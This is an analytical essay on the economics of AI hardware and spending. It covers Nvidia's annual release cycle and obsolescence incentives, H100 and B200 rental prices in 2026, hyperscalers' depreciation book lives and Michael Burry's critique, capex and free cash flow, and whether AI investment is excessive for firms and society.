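Nvidia now releases a new chip architecture every year instead of every two, Dubach notes. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told customers in March 2025 that the company published its "annual rhythm" of releases so they could plan, VentureBeat reported. In the same speech he said that "when Blackwell starts shipping in volume, you couldn't give Hoppers away". He jokingly called himself the "chief revenue destroyer", but conceded that "there are circumstances where Hopper is fine", according to Laptop Mag's *I'm the chief revenue destroyer*.

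Huang based his remark on the revenue a megawatt could bring in. Lockwood reads Huang's charts as showing that a megawatt of Hopper chips produced 2 million tokens per second and a megawatt of GB200s produced 9.2 million, or 4.6 times as many. Huang claimed a 25- to 40-fold advantage in his slides, but Lockwood thinks this counted speed twice. Huang's calculation also left out the price of the chips. In the illustrative megawatt, the new chips bring in an extra $100 million over five years if token prices stay the same. A chip seller with no rivals could charge nearly that much instead of $40 million, leaving the buyer with almost none of the gain.

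Hopper GPUs did not become worthless, and GPU rents rose in 2026. But a seller may profit from making its old products less valuable. Jeremy Bulow argued in 1986 that a monopolist selling long-lasting goods competes with the goods it has already sold, so it has a reason to make goods with uneconomically short lives. In 1993 Michael Waldman showed that a monopolist can get a similar result by releasing new products that make the old ones obsolete.

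For example, suppose an old chip does work worth 10 a year for two years. In the second year, its maker could release a chip that does work worth 12 and costs 5 to make. Owners would pay only 2 to upgrade, so the maker would lose money by releasing it. But if the maker stops updating the old chip's software and the old chip's work falls in value to 4, owners will pay 8 for the new one, and the maker earns 3. Society loses 3, because it spends 5 to get 2 of extra work. The maker also loses if its customers expect this, since they will pay only 14 for the old chip instead of 20. It would do better to promise continued support, but once it has sold the old chips, it is tempted to break the promise.

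Nvidia's behaviour fits this theory only partly. Its software updates have made old chips faster. Ibarra and colleagues note that engineers had to rewrite their most important low-level programs to move from Hopper to Blackwell, which discouraged replacement. They can reuse those programs on Rubin, so that upgrade is easier. Nvidia also has a small stake in the value of old chips. According to Kshirsagar, in June 2025 it owned about 7 percent of CoreWeave, which had bought at least 250,000 Nvidia GPUs, mostly H100s.

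New AI chips come out every year, but owners don't have to replace theirs that often. If the work done per megawatt triples every two years, a chip one year newer does about 1.7 times as much. That is below the 1.8 needed in the example, so an owner should skip a generation. A company filling a new data centre still benefits from yearly releases, because it can buy chips less than a year behind the best.

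Competition may also explain the faster schedule. Bulow found that a seller with rivals may prefer longer-lasting products, because a customer who already owns one won't need to buy from a rival later. Nvidia's rivals have become stronger. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici report in *The Iron(wood) Throne* (2026) that Google's latest TPU delivered up to 50 percent better performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 in a like-for-like test. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Oracle have become TPU customers. In September a cluster of AMD chips came first in an MLPerf inference test, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026).

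Google's TPU schedule supports this explanation. Until recently, Google used its TPUs itself or rented them out, so it bore the loss when old ones became less valuable, yet it still announced new generations in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Nvidia would therefore probably have had to speed up even if it gained nothing from making Hopper obsolete. But Nvidia is still dominant enough for Bulow's argument to have some force, since 80 percent of the entries in the main division of November's MLPerf training tests used its hardware.

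### Energy and materials

Replacing chips saves electricity only if the amount of computing stays the same. Where power is scarce, the new chips use as much of it as the old ones did and do more computing.

If the amount of work is fixed, replacing a chip early can reduce carbon emissions. Nvidia estimates that making one H100 emits about 164 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Running it at its full 700 watts for a year uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours, which emits roughly 2.3 tonnes on the average American grid. If a new chip had the same manufacturing emissions but did the same work on half the electricity, it would offset those emissions in about two months. This estimate leaves out the rest of the server and the cooling equipment, so the true time is longer.

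Discarded hardware also adds to electronic waste. Peng Wang and colleagues forecast in 2024 that generative AI could produce a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of it from 2020 to 2030, and that measures like reuse and longer service could cut this by 16 to 86 percent. Server design also affects the amount. On the GB200, Nvidia soldered two GPUs and a processor to one board, so one faulty GPU could mean scrapping all three. Lockwood noted that the GB300 puts them in sockets, so technicians can replace only the part that failed.

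## How long AI chips keep their value

Replacing a working chip is less wasteful if the owner can sell it or rent it out at a good price. Old chips' prices also bear on critics' claim that hyperscalers spread the cost of their chips over too many years in their accounts, and so make the AI boom look more profitable than it is. These critics compare a chip's book life, the number of years over which the accounts spread its cost, with its economic life, the time for which it earns more than it costs to run.

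### Rents and resale prices

Rents for Nvidia's H100 fell sharply before they recovered. In an October 2024 essay, *$2 H100s*, the entrepreneur Eugene Cheah wrote that the hourly rent had dropped from as much as $8 during the 2023 shortage to about $2. Amazon cut the price of its H100 and A100 servers by up to 45 percent in June 2025.

Rents rose again in 2026. The table gives rents in dollars per chip per hour. The figures up to June come from 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a research note, whose H100 prices are for one-year contracts. The prices from Ornn, a marketplace for computing power, come from 정's Korean-language report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). The October prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the November price comes from its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price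 Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Date | Kind of price | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2026 rise | Research note | 1.70 | – | 2.63 |
| June 2026 | Research note | 2.35 | – | 5.10 |
| 7 August 2026 | Ornn | 2.69 | – | – |
| 7 September 2026 | Ornn | 3.28 | 4.56 | 6.75 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Actual transactions | 2.74 | – | – |
| Mid-October 2026 | Advertised | 3.53 | – | – |
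| 28 November 2026 | "Implied" | – | – | 9.52 |

These prices do not form a single series. In October, advertised H100 rents were 29 percent higher than the rents customers paid, so the lower figure does not show that rents had fallen since September. The trend is clearer within each source. H100 rents rose almost 40 percent in the research note and 22 percent in a month on Ornn, though Ornn's price swung widely during that month. Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 percent from 1 October, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026).

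A shortage of new chips raises the price of old ones. Suppose a new chip does three times the work of an old one and rents for $4.50 an hour. While new chips are available, a customer who could use either should pay no more than $1.50 an hour for the old one. Once the new chips sell out, that limit disappears, and customers who could not get them bid against each other for the old chips.

This seems to have happened in 2026. 中财网 reports that buyers of 1,000 GPUs had to wait 12 to 15 months and that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip. 정 says companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell and Rubin chips turned to the H100. Rental prices support this explanation. In September an H100 cost half as much to rent as a B200, although the B200 can do far more than twice the work when serving large models. Customers paying that much for an H100 probably couldn't get a B200, or had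 work on which the B200's advantage was small. If so, H100 rents could fall quickly once new chips are easy to get.

Resale prices were weaker before the shortage. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that three-year-old H100 systems sold for less than half the price of new ones. A company that used a six-year book life would value a three-year-old chip at half its cost, probably more than a buyer would have paid, while a three-year book life would put its value at zero, which was too low. However, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) points out that the market for used AI chips is thin, so a few sales in a shortage or a glut can give a misleading price.

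### How often chips fail, and when owners retire them

The claim that heavily used GPUs last only one to three years rests largely on the word of one unnamed Google engineer. Meta published better evidence in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s and attributes roughly half of them to faulty GPUs or their memory. If each of those faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing about 9 percent of its chips a year. At that rate, more than half would still work after six years.

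The true loss was probably smaller, because technicians can often fix a fault by restarting or repairing the machine. If the chips had failed at the rate implied by an average life of two years, Meta would have lost about 1,200 in those 54 days. But its chips were fairly new, so the figures don't rule out a sharp rise in failures later.

Owners have kept some older chips in service for much longer than three years. Microsoft's cloud rented out servers with Nvidia's V100 from 2018 until September 2025, though some of the individual chips must have arrived late or failed early. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November 2025 that all of the company's A100s, a chip from 2020, were booked, and that it had found a new customer for a batch of H100s coming off contract at 95 percent of the original price. CoreWeave's lenders care about how long chips keep their value, so Intrator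 had reason to stress the good cases, but rents the following year moved in the direction he described.

*Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges on equipment it had decided to retire early. That is about 1 percent of Amazon's total capital spending in 2024, but the equipment originally cost more than this because the charge covers only the value still on the books.

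### What a book life does

When a company buys chips, it pays for them at once but records the cost as a yearly charge, called depreciation, over several years. If it spreads $10 billion evenly over six years, the charge is $1.67 billion a year. If it uses three years instead, the charge is $3.33 billion a year, so reported profit is $1.67 billion a year lower for the first three years and $1.67 billion a year higher for the next three.

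The choice matters most when a company is expanding. Suppose it starts buying $10 billion of chips at the beginning of every year. The table shows its total depreciation in billions of dollars.

| Year | Six-year book life | Three-year book life | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 6.67 | 10.00 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 8.33 | 10.00 | 1.67 |
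| 6 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 |

From the sixth year, the company records $10 billion in annual depreciation either way. A longer book life therefore raises profits while a company builds up its fleet, but the effect ends once its spending has been steady for long enough.

Hyperscalers have mostly lengthened the book lives of their servers since 2020, as the next table shows. The companies don't list AI servers separately from ordinary ones. The figures originally come from company filings. Hudson Labs quotes Amazon's filings from 2022 onwards in *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, and covers recent changes at Meta and Microsoft in *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* and *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*.

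| Company | Changes in server book life, in years | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 to 4 (2020), 4 to 5 (2022), 5 to 6 (2024), 6 to 5 for some equipment (2025) | 5–6 |
| Microsoft | 3 to 4 (July 2020), 4 to 6 (July 2022) | 2–6 |
| Alphabet | 3 to 4 (2021), 4 to 6 (2023) | 6 |
| Meta | 4–5 in 2023, 5 in 2024, 5.5 from January 2025 | 5.5 |
| Oracle | 4 to 5 (fiscal 2023), 5 to 6 (fiscal 2025) | 6 |
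| CoreWeave | 5 to 6 (2023) | 6 |

The changes altered depreciation by billions of dollars. Amazon's extensions cut its depreciation by $3.6 billion in 2022 and $3.2 billion in 2024. In January 2025, Amazon shortened the book life of some servers and networking equipment because of the faster "pace of technology development", especially in AI. This added $1.4 billion to its depreciation that year. In the same month, Meta lengthened the book life of its equipment, which cut its depreciation by $2.92 billion and added $1.00 to its earnings per share.

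Critics treat the contrast as proof that managers choose whatever estimate suits them. Cooper replies that accounting rules base the estimate on how long each company expects to use its own equipment, so two companies can reach different answers for the same chip. Amazon rents servers to customers who may insist on the newest ones, while Meta can move old chips to work that its users never notice. These circumstances could justify different estimates, but they don't explain why almost every change before 2025 raised profits.

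From July 2026, Microsoft spreads the cost of its data centres and offices over 25 years instead of 15, but it did not change the book life of its chips. The change barely affects profit but lowers reported capital expenditure (capex). Under American rules, a lease that covers most of a building's life normally counts as a finance lease, which Microsoft includes in capex. A 15-year lease used to cover a building's whole book life but now covers only 60 percent of it, so more leases will drop out of the total. Microsoft put its 2026 capex at about $175 billion after this adjustment and said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged.

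### Michael Burry's $176 billion

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 American housing crash, accused the big technology companies of understating depreciation, which he called "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that they would understate it by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. This would inflate profits by 26.9 percent at Oracle and 20.8 percent at Meta, according to Roytburg (2025), in *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*. Burry's estimate assumes that companies replace AI hardware every two to three years and should spread its cost over that time.

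The Economist made a similar calculation in September 2025, estimating that a three-year book life would lower the annual pre-tax profits of five hyperscalers by $26 billion, or about 8 percent. Richard Jarc, an analyst at Uncovered Alpha, put the economic life of a GPU at only one or two years. Jim Morrow of Callodine Capital called Burry "spot on", though Roytburg notes that Morrow owned no technology shares and would benefit if they fell.

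Nvidia replied that its customers assume useful lives of four to six years because they have seen how long the chips last and how heavily they use them. Nvidia has an interest in that answer because it sells the chips. According to Ma, analysts at Alpine Macro argued that rising demand for inference would keep older chips in use. They also expected Chinese buyers to take American chips, through the black market if necessary.

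The accusation of fraud is the weakest part of Burry's claim, because an estimate can be badly wrong without being dishonest. According to National Law Review, American accounting rules treat a change in an asset's book life as a revised estimate, not the correction of an error. The companies also disclose these changes and their effect on profit, which lets critics calculate the difference.

If Burry is right about how long chips last, his total is now too low, because companies have spent so much. Two-thirds of capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft comes to about $277 billion for 2025 and $487 billion for 2026. Spreading that spending over six years instead of three cuts annual depreciation by $46 billion for the 2025 purchases and $81 billion for the 2026 purchases. By the end of 2028, the cumulative difference would be about $300 billion, excluding Oracle and anything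 the four companies buy after 2026.

However, the price evidence counts against a two-year economic life. At October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour, an H100 rented out 80 percent of the time earns about $19,000 a year. Kshirsagar puts the chip's original price at about $30,000. The chip and its share of the server and cooling use roughly $900 of electricity a year, assuming 1.3 kilowatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Scrapping the chip would make sense only if the owner badly needed its power connection for something better.

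The evidence that AI chips last six years is less conclusive. Nvidia launched the H100 in September 2022 but sold most of them later, so many are only two or three years old. Their rental prices also depend on a shortage that may end before the chips are six years old. The A100 and V100 did last that long for some owners, but Nvidia was releasing new designs more slowly then.

Jarc responded to the rental evidence by arguing that demand for old chips is high only because a few companies use investors' money to sell computing below cost, and that rents would fall if that money ran out. In July 2026 Microsoft said that nearly 90 percent of its cloud revenue for the year came from customers other than frontier model companies, so its cloud business as a whole doesn't depend on those companies. But that revenue includes ordinary computing and software, and the share for AI chips alone could be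 quite different.

A chip that loses value quickly at first and slowly afterwards may need larger depreciation charges in its early years instead of a shorter life. American rules allow this, as National Law Review notes, but hyperscalers generally charge the same amount every year. Cooper's main concern is that American rules, unlike international ones, don't require companies to depreciate each major part of an asset separately. Suppose a $10 million system contains $6 million of chips that last four years and $4 million of other equipment that lasts ten. Depreciating the parts separately produces a charge of $1.9 million a year for the first four years, but using a single six-year life produces a charge of only $1.67 million. The early charges are then too low even if six years is a reasonable average.

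### What a book life says about waste

Depreciating chips over a short period would not prove that companies replace them wastefully. A company might use chips for three years, sell them at a good price and buy better ones. It would depreciate only the cost it didn't expect to recover from the sale, and the buyer could use the old chips for years. Even without a buyer, replacing chips can be worthwhile if the new ones earn enough more from the same power. Rajgopal also points out that the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove the original investment earned enough.

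Too long a book life can encourage over-investment by making a poor investment look good. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips that bring in $3.5 billion a year after running costs. It would report a profit of $1.83 billion a year with a six-year book life, but only $0.17 billion with a three-year one. If the chips stop earning after three years, they will have brought in $10.5 billion, only $0.5 billion more than they cost. Managers whose bonuses depend on reported profit, and investors who rely on it, would be much keener to expand if the accounts used the six-year life.

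Cooper argues that such mistakes come to light because a company that retires equipment early must write off the value still on its books. Rapid growth weakens this correction. Suppose a company uses a six-year book life but retires its chips after three years, while its purchases grow by 70 percent a year, about as fast as the four biggest spenders' capex. Each year, its combined depreciation and write-offs would be 23 percent lower than the depreciation it would report using a three-year life, because the write-offs apply to older purchases, which were smaller. The shortfall would disappear only after the company stopped growing, too late to affect the decision to build.

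Chips waiting for electricity make profits look higher, whatever their book life, because companies don't record depreciation on equipment until it enters service. Morrow told Roytburg that $35 billion of GPUs without power depreciates by a billion dollars each month. That may be a fair estimate of the value they lose, but none of it appears as depreciation in the accounts. By National Law Review's figures, hyperscalers had more than $100 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of 2025, including unfinished buildings.

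Investors can look beyond reported profits to free cash flow, which counts the full price of a chip when the company pays for it. Negative free cash flow worried shareholders in autumn 2026. Barclays had already cut its forecasts of AI companies' 2025 earnings by up to 10 percent to allow for faster depreciation, Kshirsagar reports. Depreciation is also catching up with spending. At AWS it rose from 11 percent of sales in the first quarter of 2024 to 19 percent two years later, according to Hudson Labs, yet the operating margin stayed at about 38 percent. AWS has so far offset the increase through growth and savings elsewhere.

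### Pricing below long-run cost

Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University and Felix Chen argue that long book lives also harm competition. In a draft paper, *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), they consider a company that spends $100 billion on AI infrastructure, half of it on computing hardware. If the hardware lasts three years but has a book life of six, the company reports $8.3 billion of annual depreciation instead of $16.7 billion. They call the difference a "capital subsidy" and estimate it at $25 billion a year for the industry, based on $300 billion of investment in 2025.

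In their account, the higher reported profit lets a hyperscaler raise money cheaply and charge its partner developer less for computing. Kshirsagar estimates this cushion at $6.5 billion a year for Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI. The developer can then sell AI services to businesses at prices that won't cover the cost of replacing the chips. Those businesses spend months building the services into their work and sign multi-year contracts. By the time the true cost appears in the accounts, in the fourth or fifth year, switching is so expensive that customers stay even if a newcomer offers something better or cheaper.

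Unlike an ordinary subsidy, this one involves no transfer of money. Microsoft pays Nvidia the same price whatever book life it chooses, so a longer book life gives it no extra cash to fund lower prices. It can only help Microsoft charge less if investors or lenders misread the accounts, or if managers set prices from recorded costs. Microsoft could also use its large profits from other products to cover losses on AI without changing its accounts. A long book life would make those losses less visible, which might matter more to a company with impatient shareholders.

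GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, fits part of the argument. In June 2026 Microsoft began charging businesses by usage. Growing use had been reducing profit margins, and Microsoft said they improved after the change. Copilot's revenue grew by more than 60 percent in a quarter, so customers evidently did not leave in large numbers. Microsoft may have priced the service low to win customers and raised the price once they depended on it. It may equally have failed to foresee how much computing AI agents would use, and there is no evidence here that book lives explain the pricing.

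Kshirsagar and Chen also estimate that by 2030 AI companies will fall more than $1.5 trillion a year short of the revenue they need, compared with an estimate of $800 billion by the consultancy Bain. They attribute the difference to short chip lives, but most of it comes from their method. They divide annual capital needs by a required return of 15 to 20 percent, which gives the revenue at which capital spending would be 15 to 20 percent of sales, not the revenue needed to earn that return. At the midpoints of their ranges, this method produces a gap of about $1.3 trillion even if chips last as long as companies' accounts assume.

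The argument about customers depends on models no longer improving much, since customers have little reason to switch when all models are about equally good. In October 2025 Kshirsagar and Chen thought this plateau was more likely, but models have improved rapidly since then. A business that wouldn't switch suppliers to save a little money may switch for a model that can do work its current one can't.

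They also expected short chip lives to protect the leading companies after a crash, because three-year-old chips would be of little use to newcomers, unlike the cheap fibre left by the telecoms bust. If old chips keep earning for five or six years, newcomers could buy useful hardware from failed companies, at least for inference.

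## Whether the spending is too high

Overbuilding costs less when chips keep their value, but companies can still build too much. What counts as too much differs for a firm's owners, the industry and society.

### Revenue and cash in late 2026

A firm's owners need to know whether new data centres will earn more than they cost. The table gives results from 龙 and Fitzgerald for July to September 2026, in billions of dollars. Microsoft's revenue is for Azure, the part of its cloud business that rents out computing.

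| Company | Cloud revenue | Growth over a year | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 46.0 | 39% | 78.7 | −33.5 |
| Microsoft | 33.2 | 48% | 45.2 | 18.6 |
| Alphabet | 30.7 | 103% | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | – | – | 34.9 | −2.1 |

Growth sped up at all three cloud companies at once. Azure had grown 43 percent in the previous quarter and Google Cloud 82 percent, while Amazon's AWS had its fastest growth in almost five years. If one of them had been growing mainly by taking business from the others, at least one of the others should have slowed. Such business stealing therefore seems to have been limited so far, although the cloud companies' customers may still be renting computing to beat each other.

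Google's figure overstates the growth in demand for rented computing because it now includes sales of complete TPU systems. These sales bring in revenue at once, while rent arrives over several years. Google called the sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*).

Spending grew even faster than revenue at most of these companies. The four together spent 84 percent more than a year earlier, and their combined free cash flow over twelve months fell from $209 billion to $62 billion. The rating agency S&P expects six hyperscalers, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until about 2029. But a company pays for a data centre before earning anything from it, so if its purchases grow fast enough, it will run short of cash even when every data centre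 earns a good return.

A rough calculation shows how much growth would justify the spending. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet plan to spend about $590 billion in 2026. Suppose two-thirds of this buys equipment that lasts six years, the rest buys buildings that last twenty, and the owners want a return of 10 percent a year. The investment then has to bring in about $113 billion a year after running costs. AWS keeps roughly 58 cents of each dollar of revenue before depreciation. If all three companies have that margin, they need $195 billion of extra revenue a year. Their cloud revenue is running at about $440 billion a year, so it has to grow by 44 percent, which is less than the 56 percent it grew over the past year.

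If the equipment lasts only four years, the required growth rises to 58 percent. The case for the spending therefore depends on how long the chips last as well as on demand.

This target is too high in that Amazon's spending includes warehouses and all three companies use part of their capacity for their own products. It is too low in that it ignores taxes and assumes that none of the new chips replace old ones. It also uses an average return, whereas a firm's best level of spending depends on what its last data centre earns, which could be much less. The target will rise in 2027 if spending does. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. That is close to the growth needed to justify this year's spending, so it would not justify a much larger budget.

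### What the order books are worth

A company's backlog is the revenue it is due under contracts it has not yet fulfilled. Microsoft's backlog from business customers reached $677 billion in September 2026, up 73 percent in a year. Google Cloud's reached 3.7 trillion yuan, or more than $500 billion, according to 王 (2026), *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿*, a Chinese-language news report. A year earlier it was $155 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*.

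Signed contracts are better evidence of demand than forecasts, but they are worth only what the customers can pay. MacCarthy reports that Anthropic's commitments include at least $518 billion to six partners over the coming decade, among them Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or an average of $52 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, could cover the average payment but would leave little for staff, chips it buys directly and other expenses. If its growth stopped, several companies' backlogs would lose value at once.

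Most of the money to pay for this investment will have to come from businesses. MacCarthy cites an estimate that consumers are spending $40 billion on AI in 2026, more than triple the amount a year earlier but only about a twentieth of what the four largest spenders are investing.

A full order book doesn't guarantee a profit either. A cloud company that has promised computing at a fixed price will earn less than it planned if memory chips or electricity become more expensive before it builds the capacity. Memory prices are already soaring, according to MacCarthy.

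### A shortage now and a glut later

Computing capacity is still short. Late deliveries kept Microsoft's third-quarter spending about $5 billion below plan. Anthropic is planning its own data centres partly because of "constraints on available compute", according to the share-offering document that Klein quotes.

Morgan Stanley expects the shortage to get worse. Its analysts forecast demand for about 56 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2027, when 51 gigawatts of new facilities will open. For 2028 they forecast demand for 86 gigawatts and a supply of 68. MacCarthy cites these figures but thinks the shortage is temporary. He argues that investors in a new technology keep building until they have more facilities than customers will pay for, as they did with railways and the internet, and that prices then collapse.

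Both could be right, because today's shortage reflects what companies ordered a few years ago, and the data centres they order now will open in 2028 or later. Suppose customers want 120 units of computing today and the industry can supply 100. If capacity doubles next year and grows by 40 percent the year after, it will reach 280 units. Demand would have to grow by 53 percent a year to fill it. If demand grows by 40 percent a year, which is still very fast, about a sixth of the capacity will stand idle. A doubling in one year is plausible, since MacCarthy reports that SemiAnalysis expects data centre capacity to double in 2027.

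Morgan Stanley's forecast is similarly sensitive. Its figures imply that demand will grow by 54 percent between 2027 and 2028, but the 2028 shortage would disappear if demand grew by only 21 percent. A demand forecast in gigawatts also depends on an assumed price, because some customers would stop renting computing if rents rose and others would rent more if they fell.

MacCarthy's argument has the opposite weakness. Past booms suggest that a glut is likely at some point, but they don't show whether it will come in 2028 or 2035. By 2035, AI companies might have earned enough to justify the whole investment. Opposition to new data centres could also delay the glut. MacCarthy reports that Texas and New York have halted construction of new AI data centres, and that Pennsylvania and Oregon have imposed new limits.

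If demand slows, long contracts will make it hard for companies to cut back. Alphabet has $924 billion of purchase commitments and has promised another $152 billion, mostly for leases that have not yet begun. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that these commitments, $1.08 trillion in all, extend past 2031. They are about twice Google Cloud's backlog, so revenue from Google's own products and from customers who have not yet signed will have to cover the rest.

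### What firms must believe

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates how productive AI would have to become for the spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to break even. The model assumes that firms invest until the last dollar just earns its required return. In the model, if AI companies become twice as productive, they will want twice as much capital.

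The five firms spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of the firms' capital wears out or becomes obsolete each year and that the 2022 spending only replaced this loss. The firms must then have owned $620 billion of capital. From 2024 to 2027 they will spend an estimated $2,452 billion. If productivity rises by a factor of B, then

2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (B − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × B].

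The 0.25 covers replacement in the first year, and B − 1 covers the expansion. The last term covers three years of replacing a quarter of the larger stock. Solving the equation gives a B of about 2.7, so the firms are investing as if the AI sector had become 2.7 times as productive.

That single jump would raise American GDP by about 5 percent by 2030, or 0.8 percent a year. Among other economists, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by about 0.7 percent in total over ten years, while Aldasoro and colleagues put the median estimate of the productivity gain at about 0.5 percentage points a year. Output usually rises by more than productivity because firms add capital too, so the median estimate could mean about 0.75 points of extra growth a year. If so, the expectations behind the investment are close to the median forecast but far above the lowest ones.

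The calculation can't show that the investment will pay, because Wachter and Wachter start by assuming that it will and work out what would make this true. They point out that managers may all be too optimistic, as they were in the fibre boom. If productivity only doubles, their equation gives $1,705 billion as the right amount to invest, and the firms will have spent about $750 billion too much.

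The firms could also hold expectations that can't all come true. If each firm expected to be the only survivor and built only for its own needs, the calculation would apply to each separately. Amazon's spending would then imply a doubling of productivity, Microsoft's a 3.6-fold rise and Oracle's a sixfold rise. Every firm would still expect a large gain, but most would be building for customers they would never get.

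Firms may also be spending too little. Managers may be too cautious, and firms with market power may limit investment to keep prices high. In either case, the true productivity gain would be larger than 2.7-fold.

### Two opposite errors

Even a firm that forecasts demand perfectly can spend the wrong amount for society. It may invest too much because it profits from taking rivals' customers (business stealing), or too little because it ignores what its own customers gain beyond the price they pay.

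Michael Spence explained in 1976 that a firm may fail to launch a worthwhile product because it can't charge customers for its full value, or may launch a wasteful one because it takes sales from rivals. N. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston showed in 1986 that this "business stealing" can bring too many firms into a market, but that too few may enter when newcomers offer different products.

Suppose a developer can spend $6 billion on a better model. The table gives two invented cases, in billions of dollars.

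| | Small improvement | Large improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's extra profit before the cost | 10 | 5 |
| Profit its rivals lose | 8 | 1 |
| Customers' gain beyond what they pay | 1 | 4 |
| Developer's result after the cost | +4 | −1 |
| Society's result after the cost | −3 | +2 |

The small improvement attracts many customers who were almost as happy with a rival's model. The developer makes $4 billion, but society loses $3 billion. The large improvement would let the model do work that no existing model can do, but competition would keep its price low. The developer would lose money, so it doesn't build the model, although society would have gained $2 billion.

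A firm has too strong an incentive to invest when the profit it takes from rivals is larger than the benefits to others that it can't charge for, and too weak an incentive when that profit is smaller. Those benefits can include what customers gain and what other firms learn by copying its methods.

### How fast a leading model loses its market

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* measures both effects in the market for AI models. The study covers 358 model versions that 41 developers sold through OpenRouter between February 2024 and October 2026. It estimates each version's share of revenue from prices, test scores and the weekly token counts that OpenRouter publishes for each model.

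A version's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, do not change after release, so customers who leave have usually found something better elsewhere. The study calls a version "frontier" if it is among the most capable tenth on sale when it is released. The median frontier version lost half of its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period, three-quarters within twenty, and about 96 percent over the first year.

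Newer versions from rivals took about four-fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers switch between versions from the same company. Price cuts on older models explained almost none of the loss. The four-fifths estimate is uncertain because it is based on 28 versions that were still on sale a year later. With a different definition of the frontier, the estimate falls to about two-thirds.

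The speed of the decline varied by use. A frontier version lost half its share in nine weeks in programming and in about seven months in role-play, but there was no measurable decline in translation.

A version can lose almost all of its market share without losing much revenue, because the market is growing fast. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version that stayed on sale earned only 8 percent less in dollars. But OpenRouter has grown faster than the largest developers. If the market had grown only as fast as their revenue, the version's earnings would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent.

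A 96 percent fall in a version's share also doesn't mean that 96 percent of the investment was wasted. The old version still works as well as it did, and customers leave because they prefer something else. The price of a given level of capability fell by about 71 percent a year, almost entirely because better or cheaper models arrived, and customers kept much of the benefit. Developers also carry data and methods from one version to the next. A developer's lead in capability shrinks by about 40 to 50 percent a year, much more slowly than a single version loses its share.

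### Why the study finds too little investment

To compare the two errors, the economists divide the profit a developer takes from its rivals by the gains its customers don't pay for. A ratio above 1 would mean too much investment, and their main estimate is 0.74.

The calculation assumes three developers, each with 27 percent of the market. The remaining 19 percent goes to free services and smaller or open models, which are assumed to earn no profit. When one developer improves its model, it draws customers from everyone else in proportion to their shares. Of every 73 customers it gains, 54 come from the two rival developers, which lose profit, and 19 come from the alternatives, which have no profit to lose. The share taken from rivals is therefore 54/73, or 0.74.

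Customers' sensitivity to price does not affect this ratio in the economic model, because two effects cancel. If customers care more about price, a better AI model is worth less money to them, which reduces the gains they don't pay for. Developers also earn thinner margins, so there is less profit to take from rivals.

Because of its assumptions about demand and pricing, the formula gives a ratio below 1 whenever anyone uses the free or open alternatives. The data determine only how far below 1 it is. The ratio rose from 0.64 to 0.79 as the alternatives lost ground after May 2025.

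The economists also made the comparison without the pricing formula, using gross margins of 40 to 80 percent and several estimates of price sensitivity. The ratio ranged from 0.15 to 0.89. At a margin of 80 percent, it would exceed 1 only if customers were more sensitive to price than in any of those estimates. This is better evidence, but none of the estimates comes from a pricing experiment. The lowest estimate implies that developers could raise profits by charging more, which is hard to believe in a competitive market.

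The data also come from a single marketplace, whose customers are mostly software developers who can change models by editing one line. A bank that has spent months testing a model will switch more slowly. The main comparison holds rivals' strategies fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that one developer's new model leads the others to spend more. In a simulation that allows for such responses, developers still release models too rarely, but the economists could solve it only for some release costs.

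Finally, the study is about models rather than chips, and society could benefit from better models and still have too many data centres. If three developers each build enough capacity to serve the whole market, two-thirds of the total may be unnecessary, however good their models are.

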